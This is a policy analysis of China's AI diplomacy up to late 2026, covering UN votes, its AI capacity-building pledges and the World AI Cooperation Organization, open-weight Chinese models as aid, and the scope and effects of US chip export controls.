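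A different Chinese resolution better shows how governments vote when the objection is in the text. In *Promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses in the context of international security* (2024), the UN General Assembly noted with concern the "undue and increasing restrictions on exports" of materials, equipment and technology for peaceful purposes. It also criticized "unilateral coercive measures" and affirmed the "equal rights of all States in terms of peaceful uses". The Assembly recorded 105 votes in favor, 53 against and 24 abstentions on 2 December 2024, five months after resolution 78/311 had passed without a vote.

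China had first put a resolution on peaceful uses to the Assembly in December 2021. The vote was 78 in favour and 53 against, with 32 abstentions, according to the UN General Assembly's *Promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses in the context of international security* (2021). Over three years China gained 27 votes, while the number of opponents stayed the same. A growing majority of those voting therefore supports its complaint about export restrictions, but the opposition remains large.

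The comparison is imperfect because the resolution on peaceful uses draws on the treaties against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and does not mention AI. A government might vote against it to protect controls on those weapons without having a settled opinion about AI chips. Still, the vote makes it hard to present the consensus of July 2024 as support for China's view of export controls. Governments agreed on helping poorer countries with AI, but the terms required nothing specific from any of them.

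### UN decisions up to December 2026

In resolution 78/311, the Assembly looked forward to two other pieces of UN work, which both appeared in September 2024. According to the United Nations, the secretary-general's advisory body on AI recommended a global fund on AI and a network of AI centres to provide expertise and training data, especially for developing countries. Member states then took up many of these recommendations in the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation.

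Most of the UN's later measures came from the compact rather than the Chinese resolution. The compact led to the United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025), in which the secretary-general set out possible ways to fund the work, and to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations* (Mills, 2026) reports that the panel's 40 experts began a three-year term on 12 February 2026. China, meanwhile, pursued capacity-building through its own programmes.

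By late 2026, agreement on AI at the UN had become harder to reach. In November the Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic questions, approved a draft on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. The United States and the European Union objected, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). Russia wrote the draft, which supports the scientific panel and a UN dialogue on AI governance, according to RAPSI's *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ* (2026).

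Dmitry Chumakov, Russia's deputy ambassador to the UN, said supporters of Russia's draft AI resolution wanted a digital future not dictated by certain countries and corporations. According to Vesti's *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН принял предложенную Россией резолюцию по ИИ* (2026), the draft's sponsors stressed that AI must not become a monopoly of selected states or companies, and called for wider access for developing countries. China argues much the same. Yet more governments opposed the draft or abstained than supported it. Some may have been reacting to Russia's sponsorship or to the role the draft gave the UN, so the vote is weak evidence that support for capacity-building has fallen.

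China also brought back its resolution on peaceful uses. After a committee approved it in late October 2026, foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said the text urged countries to avoid restrictions that conflict with their own international obligations, Yicai reported. Under that wording, a government that considers its export controls lawful would not have to change them.

The full Assembly adopted the resolution on 4 December, Beijing time. It was the fourth such text the Assembly had passed. Xinhua reported that another spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, then linked the resolution directly to AI, saying that the rapid development of AI and other new technologies was widening the gap between North and South. He also condemned the abuse of export controls and the building of a technological "iron curtain". In 2024 China had kept AI capacity-building and export restrictions in separate resolutions,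 and only the capacity-building resolution passed without a vote.

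## What has China delivered on AI capacity-building?

By December 2026 China had trained small groups of officials and specialists from developing countries and founded an international AI organization that had not started work. Chinese companies had also published capable AI models that anyone can download. The government made its largest numerical promises only in July 2026, so most were still unfulfilled. In October it released a progress report on its 2024 plan, but the spokesperson who presented it gave no totals for people trained, money spent or computing power supplied.

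### The 2024 plan and its successors

Foreign Minister Wang Yi presented the AI Capacity-Building Action Plan for Good and for All on 25 September 2024, at a meeting that China and Zambia hosted on the sidelines of the UN General Assembly. More than 80 countries sent senior representatives, according to Lingua Sinica's *China and Zambia Co-Host UN High-Level Meeting on International Cooperation*. The plan grew out of resolution 78/311, according to the AI Ethics and Governance Institute's *Artificial Intelligence Capacity-Building Action Plan For Good and For All* (2024).

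In the plan, China proposed five areas of cooperation: AI infrastructure, the use of AI in industry, training, data and safety. It also listed ten actions it would take itself, according to a foreign ministry briefing carried by NetEase. One was to promote the "connectivity" of AI and digital infrastructure. Progress on that aim is hard to assess because even one shared data centre would count.

Training is the best-documented result. China Daily (2025) reported that 37 representatives of 35 developing countries attended a six-day workshop at Tsinghua University in May 2025. A third workshop opened that October at East China Normal University in Shanghai, and another ran for six days at Peking University in September 2026. According to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, China's science ministry held a separate two-week course in Shanghai in April 2026 for 21 people from 12 countries,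 including Pakistan, Indonesia and Ethiopia.

Chinese diplomats also use the workshops to present their policy. Sun Xiaobo, the foreign ministry's coordinator for AI affairs, said at the opening of the Shanghai session that AI should not become "a game of the rich countries and the wealthy", according to the ministry's *The 3rd Workshop on AI Capacity Building Held in Shanghai* (2025). At Peking University, Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin warned against letting "individual countries and a handful of enterprises" monopolize AI resources, as quoted in Global Times' *China to work with all parties to ensure AI delivers sustainable value* (2026). Foreign officials praised China's leadership at the May 2025 workshop, but guests at an opening ceremony usually praise the host.

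In 2024 China set up the Group of Friends for International Cooperation on AI Capacity-Building at the UN. In UN usage, a group of friends is an informal group of delegations that want to promote a subject. It has no budget of its own and cannot make binding decisions. Zambia's ambassador to the UN co-chairs this one, according to Tsinghua University's *The Second Workshop on AI Capacity Building held*. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says that in May 2026 China urged the group to advance the UN's scientific panel on AI and its Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The group can help poorer countries coordinate before a negotiation, but it does not supply them with engineers or chips.

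In September 2025, again during the General Assembly, China launched the AI Plus International Cooperation Initiative. "AI Plus" is its domestic policy of using AI throughout the economy. Under the initiative, China invites other countries to run AI Plus programmes suited to their own conditions, according to People's Daily's *人工智能应该是造福全人类的国际公共产品* (2026). China has since written support for AI capacity-building in the Global South into its five-year plan for 2026 to 2030, which suggests that this support will outlast a round of summits.

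### The promises of July 2026

The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's main economic planning agency, and other departments published an AI Cooperation and Development Action Plan on 17 July 2026. Xinhua's *AI Cooperation and Development Action Plan Released* (2026) lists eight initiatives covering data, computing power, open source, applications, talent, standards, safety and ethics.

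The computing initiative matters most to poor countries. The NDRC proposed to link computing facilities across borders and to offer developing countries affordable AI computing services, according to Science and Technology Daily's *《人工智能合作发展行动计划》公布* (2026). The newspaper's summary of the plan gives no quantity, price or starting date, and whether a ministry in Lusaka or Vientiane can use the service will depend on those details.

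Some of the other initiatives are more specific. The NDRC wants to set up cross-border "trusted data spaces" in certain fields, where organizations in different countries could exchange data under agreed safeguards. It also wants to train top AI specialists jointly with other countries and to share information about cyber threats.

The NDRC also released ten case studies of Chinese cooperation abroad, the third such collection in three years. They cover more countries and more uses of AI than the earlier collections, according to China Daily's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026). Because the NDRC chose the cases itself, they are evidence that projects exist, but readers cannot tell from them how many others failed.

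In a speech the same day, Xi Jinping said China would provide developing countries with 5,000 places in AI training and seminar programmes over five years, according to Xinhua's *Xi calls for equitable global AI governance, unveils new cooperation body* (2026). China would also develop AI application centres with six regional or political groups: BRICS, the Shanghai Cooperation Organization, the African Union, the Arab League, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) and the Community of Latin American and Caribbean States (CELAC). And it would enable 30 countries to use MAZU, an AI-based weather-warning system.

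MAZU is the easiest of the three pledges to judge, because a national weather service can confirm whether it receives the warnings, and forecasters can compare them with the storms that follow. The pledge on centres is much vaguer. Xinhua's report names the partners but gives no host cities, staff numbers or budgets, and the African Union's centre alone would serve 55 member states.

### How far 5,000 places go

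Five thousand places over five years is 1,000 a year. The Group of 77, the main bloc of developing countries at the UN, has 134 members. An even split would give each member about 37 places over the five years, or between seven and eight a year.

That would help Dominica a good deal, since it has about 70,000 people and a small civil service, but it would make little difference in Nigeria, which has more than 200 million people. China may distribute the places unevenly, and it has good reason to favour countries that can use the training.

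The pledge still requires a large increase in activity. At the size of the May 2025 workshop, China would need about 27 workshops a year to fill 1,000 places. Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning presented the September 2026 workshop as a first step towards the 5,000, according to Legal Daily's *外交部介绍中方举办新一期人工智能能力建设研讨班情况* (2026). That workshop drew participants from 37 countries, and if each country sent one person, it filled less than 1 per cent of the 5,000 places. Courses run by other ministries may also count, which would make the target easier to reach.

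The length of the courses matters as much as the number of places. If every place were in a six-day workshop, the whole pledge would amount to 30,000 days of attendance, the same as fifty students taking a three-year degree with 200 teaching days a year. Six days is enough to teach a regulator which questions to ask a supplier, but not enough to train someone to adapt a language model. Places on courses lasting several months would be worth far more, but Xi did not specify how many there would be.

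### The October 2026 progress report

China released its progress report on the 2024 plan in October 2026 at the Global Governance Forum in Xiong'an, a new city south of Beijing. Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said the report reviewed two years of results, experience and cases, according to China News Service's *外交部：欢迎更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (2026). He also said China had kept its word and taken "a series of major actions".

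Guo also relayed the report's main principle, that access to technology is the starting point and independent development is the goal. This is a demanding standard, and a better one than the number of workshops held. China would meet it where a country could build and maintain its own systems after the Chinese trainers left. Guo gave no figures that would help apply it.

Outsiders can check some of the record for themselves, as the table shows.

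| Promise | Position in early December 2026 | Who could confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Training under the 2024 plan | Several workshops and courses held, mostly for a few dozen people | Participants and host universities |
| 5,000 training places | First workshop held in September 2026 | Participants' governments |
| Six application centres | Announced in July 2026 | The six partner groups |
| MAZU for 30 countries | Announced in July 2026 | National weather services |
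| Computing services for developing countries | Announced in July 2026 | Customers, from their bills and hours of use |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | 38 founding members by China's count; China has ratified | Member governments |

Most of these checks would show only that an activity took place. To learn whether it helped, a researcher would have to ask participants a year later what they had built, bought or regulated differently. The Chinese accounts describe many opening ceremonies but no such follow-up.

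### The World AI Cooperation Organization

WAICO could eventually run many of these programmes. Any state may join. Its Council will make decisions and its Secretariat will carry them out, according to *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, by SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese technical standards. The Council may also set up working groups and admit non-member states and international organizations as observers.

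WAICO has three priorities. It will build capacity through training, joint research, technical cooperation and policy exchanges. It will match countries that need AI tools with others that can supply them. It will also help carry out the UN's Global Digital Compact and development goals. The matching service may be the most valuable of these to China, because a secretariat in Shanghai will probably know Chinese suppliers best.

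SESEC lists 37 members, including the eight that signed at the end of July.

| Region, as SESEC groups them | Signed on 16 July 2026 | Signed on 30–31 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Asia | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
| Africa | Algeria, Senegal, Cameroon, Congo (Brazzaville), Ethiopia, Kenya, Zambia, Mozambique, Lesotho, South Africa | Togo, Sudan, Tanzania |
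| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |
| Europe | Belarus, Serbia | Georgia |

The United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea and every member of the European Union are missing from the list, as expected. The absences among developing countries are more notable, since WAICO exists to serve them. BRICS members India, Egypt and the United Arab Emirates had not signed, nor had Nigeria, Mexico, Saudi Arabia or Bangladesh. More than 140 governments had co-sponsored resolution 78/311, which committed them to nothing, and about a quarter as many signed the WAICO agreement in its first two weeks. Some of the others may need more time, because a treaty usually needs approval from several ministries and often a parliament.

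SESEC quotes a Chinese estimate that the 37 members cover nearly half of the world's territory and population. Their share of population is somewhat lower, at roughly 40 per cent, or about 3.3 billion people, of whom 1.4 billion live in China.

SESEC described WAICO's leadership and governance as still unsettled, and neither its account nor the Chinese Foreign Ministry's mentions a budget. If China pays for most of the budget, that could limit the organization's independence, because other members may hesitate to oppose the host in the Council, whatever the voting rules are. Some members want a share of the work. President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev of Kazakhstan offered to host a regional office for Central Asia, according to Caixin Global.

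WAICO operates outside the UN system, although China says it wants the UN to play the central role in governing AI. China's official explanation is that WAICO will help carry out what the UN has already agreed. A separate organization is also practical for Beijing. Because its members have all chosen to join, it is less exposed to the kind of divided vote that the Russian draft on AI received at the UN in November 2026. But its membership is narrower than the UN's, and it has less claim to speak for everyone.

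The UN has its own programme. According to Caixin Global, António Guterres told the Shanghai conference that more than 20 countries, including China, had joined a UN network for AI capacity-building, and that the UN would soon propose a global fund for AI development. A developing country could therefore end up applying to two bodies for the same training.

### Open-weight models as development aid

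Chinese companies, rather than ministries, may have made the most useful contribution. Chinese open-weight models have passed 10 billion downloads, according to Economic Daily's *开放协作托举人工智能普惠发展* (2026). Alibaba alone has released more than 470 Qwen models, with over 4 billion reported downloads.

These figures are a poor measure of how much developing countries use the models. Each request for a file counts as a download, so a company that automatically fetches the same model every night adds hundreds to the count in a year. The totals also include downloads within China and in rich countries. Economic Daily wrote that Qwen is helping developers in Africa and Latin America to overcome language gaps and combine the models with local knowledge. That is plausible, and many countries need such help, but the newspaper named no project or country and gave no number of users.

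Whether open models count as aid depends partly on how aid is defined. Companies publish them for business reasons, such as attracting developers and selling cloud services. But Chinese officials present them as a public good, and a recipient has little reason to care about the motive. In Shanghai, Guterres called China's development of open-source models valuable for the world, according to Caixin Global.

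A country that uses published weights avoids the cost of training a large model but still has to pay to run it. A model with 8 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 16 gigabytes and fits on a single good graphics card. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes. Running it would require at least 13 data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and more once people began to use it. Most poor countries can therefore run small open models fairly easily, but the largest ones, which are usually the most capable, remain expensive to run.

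The World Bank's *Digital Progress and Trends Report 2025* (2025) lists four foundations a country needs for AI: connectivity, compute, context (data that reflect local languages and conditions) and competency (skills). Published model weights supply none of these, so a health ministry that builds its model for nurses on Qwen still has most of the work to do.

Scholars in China have noted the same limits. In *分化的南方* ("The Divided South"), Cai and Guan (2026) describe computing power and chips as the entry threshold for the Global South. They argue that unequal access to infrastructure, capital and rule-making is dividing developing countries from one another. Kazakhstan and Lesotho, both members of WAICO, are unlikely to need the same help.

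A country also needs people who can judge when a model is unsafe to use. According to Economic Daily, Zeng Yi, a professor at Renmin University in Beijing, said that developing countries should set up ways to assess risk even if they have little computing power, and use international cooperation to train local specialists. Short courses could help train them, because testing a model for a particular job takes much less hardware than building one.

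### Dependence and its alternatives

Critics worry that accepting China's help will leave recipients dependent on it. Kendra Schaefer warned in DigiChina about dependence on the Chinese "stack", meaning the chips, cloud services, models and applications that work together. A government that adopts one layer often finds it convenient to buy the next from the same country.

SESEC raises a related concern about standards. It compares WAICO to the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of building and financing infrastructure abroad, and leaves open whether the result will be "genuine pluralism or de facto adoption of Chinese-led standards". Standards specify, for example, how a supplier must test a system or format its data. If a country's officials have trained in China and its ministries run Chinese systems, Chinese standards will seem the natural choice. Every later supplier then has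 to meet those standards, which Chinese companies already do. A link between standards, training and systems is plausible because the NDRC's plan lists common standards alongside computing services and training.

The danger varies greatly with the kind of help. Open weights create the weakest dependence. A ministry keeps its copy if relations with Beijing worsen, can run it on equipment from any country, and can replace it with another model if it is willing to repeat the adaptation and testing. Rented computing power is much riskier, since the supplier can raise the price or switch it off. A warning system such as MAZU probably falls between the two, depending on whether the local weather service can run it alone.

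Even model weights go out of date. A country that builds its services around Chinese models will want the next version, and Chinese companies may not always give it away. Schaefer said that rising training costs make paid models more tempting and that releasing powerful models is becoming riskier. She read Xi's speech as a sign that China was not yet ready to abandon open source.

The best reply to the critics is that many recipients have no independent option to lose, because a country without a data centre or an AI company must use somebody else's technology or do without. The UN secretary-general warned in the organisation's 2025 report on financing that countries lacking AI capacity could end up merely consuming technology designed elsewhere or supplying resources for it. That risk applies to American cloud services as much as to Chinese ones. Schaefer herself thought WAICO's offer more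 attractive than most of China's earlier attempts at technology governance, because developing countries are "priced out of frontier US models" and wary of institutions they did not help to build. She added that she would not be convinced of WAICO's progress until a broader range of countries had signed.

Leaders of recipient countries have said fairly clearly what they want. In Shanghai, Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Manet, asked for practical results, including wider access to advanced models and computing power. Tokayev proposed a "digital bridge" between Kazakhstan and China, according to Caixin Global. These requests are better evidence than general praise because they show a shortage that China could fill.

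Xinhua also collected favourable comments from abroad on Xi's speech. A dean at Kigali Independent University in Rwanda credited China with helping build a more balanced AI ecosystem through open models and support for capacity-building. A digital governance specialist at the University of Antananarivo in Madagascar said that closer cooperation between governments, universities and companies could narrow the gap between countries. Chinese state media chose these speakers, and neither described a project that had worked. Their comments show that China's offer appeals to some educated people in poor countries, but provide little evidence of its results.

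The United States has also made offers. Two days before Wang presented the Chinese plan in September 2024, Secretary of State Antony Blinken announced a partnership with eight American technology companies. Together with the State Department, the companies promised more than $100 million for AI access, skills and data in developing countries, a clearer financial commitment than anything in Xi's pledges. The Trump administration then turned to exports. Trump directed the Commerce Department in a July 2025 executive order to promote packages of American chips, cloud services, models and applications abroad, with the stated aim of spreading American technology and standards worldwide. The American approach is therefore open to much the same criticism about dependence as China's.

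American companies publish open-weight models too, although Schaefer wrote in July 2026 of an "absence of cheap, open U.S. alternatives". The safest course for a recipient is to take help from several suppliers without relying on any one. Thailand seems to be trying something like this. Its prime minister, Anutin Charnvirakul, spoke at the Shanghai conference and welcomed Chinese participation in a Thai platform for sharing intelligence across borders, but Thailand was not among the 37 countries that had signed the WAICO agreement by the end of July.

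## What does China oppose in export controls and technology blocs?

Chinese officials oppose American limits on the sale of advanced chips, on investment in Chinese AI and on the use of Chinese AI products. They also oppose groups of countries that organize technology supply chains among themselves. They express this opposition bluntly when they speak only for China, and mildly or not at all in most of the AI texts meant to attract other governments. American controls have made AI development in China slower and more expensive but have not stopped it. China also restricts exports, and only some of its restrictions fit Beijing's claim that it is responding to American ones.

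### How the wording varies

"Anti-containment language" is a label for passages against export controls, technology monopolies, exclusive blocs or an overly broad idea of national security. Chinese officials do not use the label.

The earliest passage about AI, in the 2023 initiative, is also the sharpest. In it, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs opposed "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups" to hold back other countries' AI, and disrupting the AI supply chain through "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures". In UN debates, a unilateral coercive measure usually means a sanction that a state imposes without the Security Council's approval. Xi announced the initiative on 18 October 2023, the day after the US Commerce Department tightened its chip rules. Chinese officials must have drafted the text before the tightening, but the first American controls were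 already a year old.

In July 2026 Xi asked countries to "jointly oppose overstretching the national security concept in the field of AI" and to reject placing one country's security above that of others. He said this right after demanding that AI stay under human control, and he did not name any country or mention chips. By objecting only to overstretching, Xi accepted that national security can justify some limits, a concession absent from the 2023 text.

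| Date | Text | Nearest passage to an objection | Who had to agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Global AI Governance Initiative | "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures" | China alone |
| July 2024 | UN resolution 78/311 | "actions inconsistent with international law" | UN members, by consensus |
| July 2024 | Shanghai Declaration | "avoid technical barriers" | No named government |
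| July 2025 | BRICS statement on AI | "avoid barriers to global AI development and supply chains" | BRICS leaders |
| July 2025 | Global AI Governance Action Plan | "reduce and remove technology barriers" | No named government |
| June 2026 | White paper on global governance | "small yards with high walls" | China alone |
| July 2026 | Xi's speech at WAIC | "overstretching the national security concept" | China alone |
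| July 2026 | WAIC chair's statement | "preserve the stability of AI industrial and supply chains" | The conference chair |

Joint texts need other governments' approval, which explains much of this pattern. At the Shanghai Cooperation Organization's summit in Tianjin in September 2025, Xi urged members to oppose "Cold War mentality, bloc confrontation and bullying practices", according to Tracking People's Daily's *Big Outcomes from the SCO Summit*. The AI passage in the leaders' joint declaration, as Geopolitechs translated it, instead emphasized technology parks, innovation clusters and the equal right to develop AI.

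However, approval does not explain everything. The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2025) reported that on 6 July 2025 the BRICS leaders condemned all unilateral coercive measures that violate international law. In their separate statement on AI, they asked only for access to components and an absence of barriers. These governments were therefore willing to sign strong language on sanctions but kept it out of the AI text. India and the United Arab Emirates had a practical reason for restraint, since they wanted American chips for their own data centres.

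China also chose mild wording when no foreign government could veto the text. Premier Li Qiang called for free trade in equipment at WAIC in July 2024, according to the law firm Akin Gump's summary, *2024 World AI Conference in Shanghai* (2024). The declaration from the same conference, published by the Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office, does not include this demand. In the 2025 action plan, the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs asked for the "open flow of non-sensitive technology resources", and so accepted that some technology is too sensitive to share freely. The 2026 chair's statement, carried by Jiemian, adds a wish for "fair participation in global competition by enterprises from all countries". The hosts probably wanted texts that visiting ministers could welcome without taking sides.

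In the June 2026 white paper, China's State Council Information Office accused unnamed countries of waging tech wars and of stretching national security to "suppress and contain" others' progress. The paper's phrase about small yards plays on "small yard, high fence", which Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had used for strict protection of a few technologies. These accusations appear in the opening chapter, on the state of the world. The paragraph on AI comes much later and is about the UN, aid and military risk.

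Spokespeople also tend to criticise controls when asked about American measures, but not when asked about capacity-building. Asked on 20 October 2026 about an American order telling federal civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI, the commerce ministry called it "a typical act of overstretching the concept of national security", according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). Six days later Guo Jiakun of the foreign ministry answered a question about capacity-building, and Xinhua reported no complaint about controls. But another spokesperson, Lin Jian, attacked "technological blockades" on the day governments signed the WAICO agreement, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *China Opposes Technical Blockade in AI* (2026).

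### American controls since October 2022

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring licences to export the fastest AI chips, and equipment for making advanced chips, to China. The rules also covered many chips that foreign factories make with American technology, so they applied to Taiwanese manufacturers as well as American ones.

The US Commerce Department had defined a restricted chip partly by how quickly it exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, responded by selling Chinese customers versions with slower connections. In October 2023 the department dropped that test, which stopped those sales, and extended licensing to more than forty other countries to prevent resale to China. In December 2024 it restricted high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. It also added 140 entities, most of them Chinese, to the Entity List,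 which names foreign organizations that need a licence to receive American goods.

In January 2025, the US Treasury began to ban some American investments in Chinese AI, chips and quantum computing and to require investors to notify it of others. Fu Cong had criticized a draft of this rule at the UN.

In January 2025, the Biden administration published its most ambitious export control measure, the AI diffusion rule, which sorted countries into three tiers for chip exports. It would also have required companies to get a licence before exporting the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, though published weights were exempt. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it.

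Trump's policy on chip sales to China has gone back and forth. In April 2025 his administration required a licence for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, and that summer it agreed to approve sales in return for 15 per cent of the revenue. In January 2026 it began reviewing applications for the more powerful H200 case by case, while still refusing the newer Blackwell chips. The Center for Global AI Innovative Governance found American statements on chips inconsistent after Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May. It said this was because Washington wanted to keep both its technological lead and its foreign customers.

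Licences for chips and chipmaking equipment, the Entity List and the investment rules remain the core of the American system in late 2026. According to *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), the Commerce Department planned to replace the tiered rule by the end of September. Members of Congress tried to write tighter chip controls into the annual defence bill. Export law also covers software and technical data, so the department can restrict an AI model without a new statute. The federal order of October 2026 limits what American agencies may use but does not restrict exports.

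### Does the Chinese argument hold?

Chinese officials usually make their case against export controls in parts. The full argument is that AI is a public good, that export controls deny countries the inputs they need to build it, and that the controls therefore violate countries' equal right to develop. The Zhongjiao Open Source Innovation Research Institute comes close to making the full argument in an analysis summarized in China Policy's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* (2026). It treats AI as a global digital public good and development as a fundamental human right, and describes American controls as a means of consolidating dominance.

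In economics, a public good is something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that nobody can easily be kept from using. Published model weights come close to meeting this definition, but chips do not, because a chip already running at capacity cannot take on another company's job, and a seller can refuse a buyer. For example, the weights of Kimi K3, an open model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, are free, but its 2.8 trillion parameters, at one byte each, would fill the memory of 35 data-centre chips.

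Chinese officials use the term more loosely, as Xi did when describing China's AI aid. He also called AI an asset that "encapsulates humanity's collective wisdom". The moral claim is that researchers in many countries built the field, so no one country should own the results. That is a reasonable argument for publishing research, but it does not entitle anyone to what a particular factory produces.

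The claim that controls deny inputs is true for China, as the evidence below on its chips shows. It is much weaker for countries that face few controls and have little money to spend. It also leaves out the inputs that remain available, including published models, research papers and older chips.

Whether export controls violate the right to develop AI depends on what that right requires. If it requires only that others not interfere, a state that declines to sell its own chips has not clearly violated it. Washington does interfere in trade between other parties when it tells a Taiwanese factory or a Dutch equipment maker whom to supply, and this is the strongest case for the Chinese complaint. If the right includes fair access to markets, almost any control aimed at one country violates it, but the main UN text on the subject supports technology transfer only on mutually agreed terms.

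China brought a complaint against the American chip controls at the World Trade Organization (WTO) in December 2022. WTO rules generally forbid restrictions on exports but let a member act to protect its essential security interests. The United States replied that national security was not a matter for the WTO to judge, and no panel has ruled. A ruling would probably have settled little, because the United States has for years blocked appointments to the WTO's appeals body, which China's white paper also complains about.

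Beijing's complaint about the federal order is its weakest. In its July 2026 position paper, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs defended each country's right to choose its own AI products and services, and American agencies exercise that right when they stop using Chinese AI. China also blocks ChatGPT for its whole population, although OpenAI does not offer it there either.

### Were third countries harmed?

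The tiered rule is the main test of China's claim that American controls hurt developing countries as well as China. The top tier included the United States and 18 allies, which could buy chips almost freely. The bottom tier included about two dozen countries under American arms embargoes, among them China, Russia, Iran and Cambodia, which could expect to be refused. All other countries were in the middle tier and faced a limit on computing power. None of the 37 countries that had signed the WAICO agreement by the end of July 2026 had been in the top tier.

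For a middle-tier country, the limit for 2025 to 2027 was 790 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of a chip's speed. Nvidia's H100 scores 15,824, so the limit came to about 50,000 H100s. Companies that met American security standards could get more. Small orders, up to about 1,700 H100s a year for each buyer, did not count towards the limit.

The US limits would hardly have affected poor countries, because their budgets would have constrained them long before the limits did. At a typical price of $25,000 each, 50,000 H100s cost $1.25 billion, more than Zambia or Laos could sensibly spend on them. A health ministry that wants a model for its nurses needs only a handful of chips and would have stayed far below the threshold for small orders.

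The limits mattered to richer countries planning large data centres, such as India, Malaysia, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. They would also have applied to 17 of the European Union's 27 members, including Poland. These governments faced months of uncertainty, but the limits never took effect, so the measurable harm was small.

The rule did treat countries unequally, based on their relations with Washington and the risk that chips would be passed on to China. When the US Commerce Department announced the rule's withdrawal, the department itself said the rule would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status".

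The October 2023 rule did take effect, and it required exporters to get licences for advanced chips going to countries such as Kazakhstan and Vietnam, both now members of WAICO. American officials were generally expected to approve civilian sales there, but licensing takes time and lets Washington block chips for a foreign data centre. Third countries can therefore fairly complain about delay and dependence. Chinese officials overstate the case if they present the controls as a main cause of the AI divide, because most countries that are behind in AI already lacked chips before October 2022.

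China's position on technology blocs is harder to assess. The most relevant bloc is Pax Silica, an American-led framework for AI supply chains launched in late 2025. *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI* (Ng and Chan, 2026) lists Japan, Britain, Australia, Israel, India and the Philippines among the signatories. George Chen, a consultant at The Asia Group, told Ng and Chan that WAICO could be seen as China's answer to Pax Silica.

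Pax Silica excludes China and makes it easier for members to buy from one another, but that alone does not obstruct anyone's AI development. The members would fit the 2023 description of an exclusive group only if they used the arrangement to deny supplies to outsiders, which members that make chips and chipmaking equipment could do. India is a member and also belongs to BRICS, so the group is not simply an alliance of rich countries against poor ones.

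The Zhongjiao institute also lists the Hiroshima AI Process, a set of voluntary principles for AI developers that the G7 countries agreed on in 2023. Countries outside this group of rich democracies had no say in the principles, but the principles do not restrict developing countries' access to chips.

### The American case for controls

In October 2022, the Commerce Department gave mainly military reasons for its export controls. It said China used advanced chips and supercomputers to develop weapons (including weapons of mass destruction), speed up military planning and support human rights abuses such as mass surveillance. The military argument is sound for the most powerful chips, because a chip that trains a weather model can also simulate a missile, and American inspectors have few ways to check what happens inside a Chinese data centre. China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which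 encourages civilian companies and the armed forces to share technology, also makes promises of civilian use harder to trust.

American officials also want to keep a technological lead. In September 2022, three weeks before the first rules, Sullivan said the United States had previously tried to stay a couple of generations ahead in certain technologies, but now had to maintain "as large of a lead as possible" in chips. Supporters can defend this as a security aim, because an army with better AI may win a war. But the aim has no natural limit, since almost any improvement in Chinese computing narrows the lead, including one that only helps hospitals. This makes the charge of overstretching persuasive here.

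More recently, American politicians and companies, including Anthropic, have accused Chinese developers of illicit distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Ng and Chan report that Beijing calls the accusation "groundless". If the accusation is right, a Chinese company could get some of the benefit of American computing power through an ordinary user account, even with chip controls in place. In October 2026 China's commerce ministry also objected to American sanctions over alleged theft of trade secrets, and credited the companies' progress to years of basic research and investment.

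### What the controls have done to Chinese AI

Graylin and colleagues report that Chinese practitioners at WAIC in July 2026 described Huawei's AI chips as roughly two generations behind the leading foreign ones. One practitioner rated them below the H100, which Nvidia introduced in 2022. Chinese developers therefore still train their most advanced models largely on Blackwell-class chips, which they access through partners abroad. Moonshot allegedly used such chips in Southeast Asia.

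Domestic chips are slower, and developers have to adapt their models to Huawei's hardware and software, which takes engineering time away from improving the models. The Chinese company Zhipu has managed to train a version of its GLM-5.2 model on Huawei chips. Huawei compensates for its weak chips mainly by linking many of them together. Its Atlas 950 SuperPoD joins up to 8,192 so that they work as one large computer. This helps with training but does much less to lower the cost of each answer a model gives.

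Chinese contacts most often asked for companies to be removed from American sanctions and export-control lists, which suggests that these restrictions were hurting China. They also wanted access to TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the most advanced chips. The contacts expected China to need about five more years to produce usable extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, the tools that print the finest patterns on chips.

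Yet Chinese models have kept improving. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group described them in DigiChina's forum as approaching the frontier. The controls have evidently not stopped Chinese developers from competing, though nobody can say how good their models would be with unlimited Nvidia chips.

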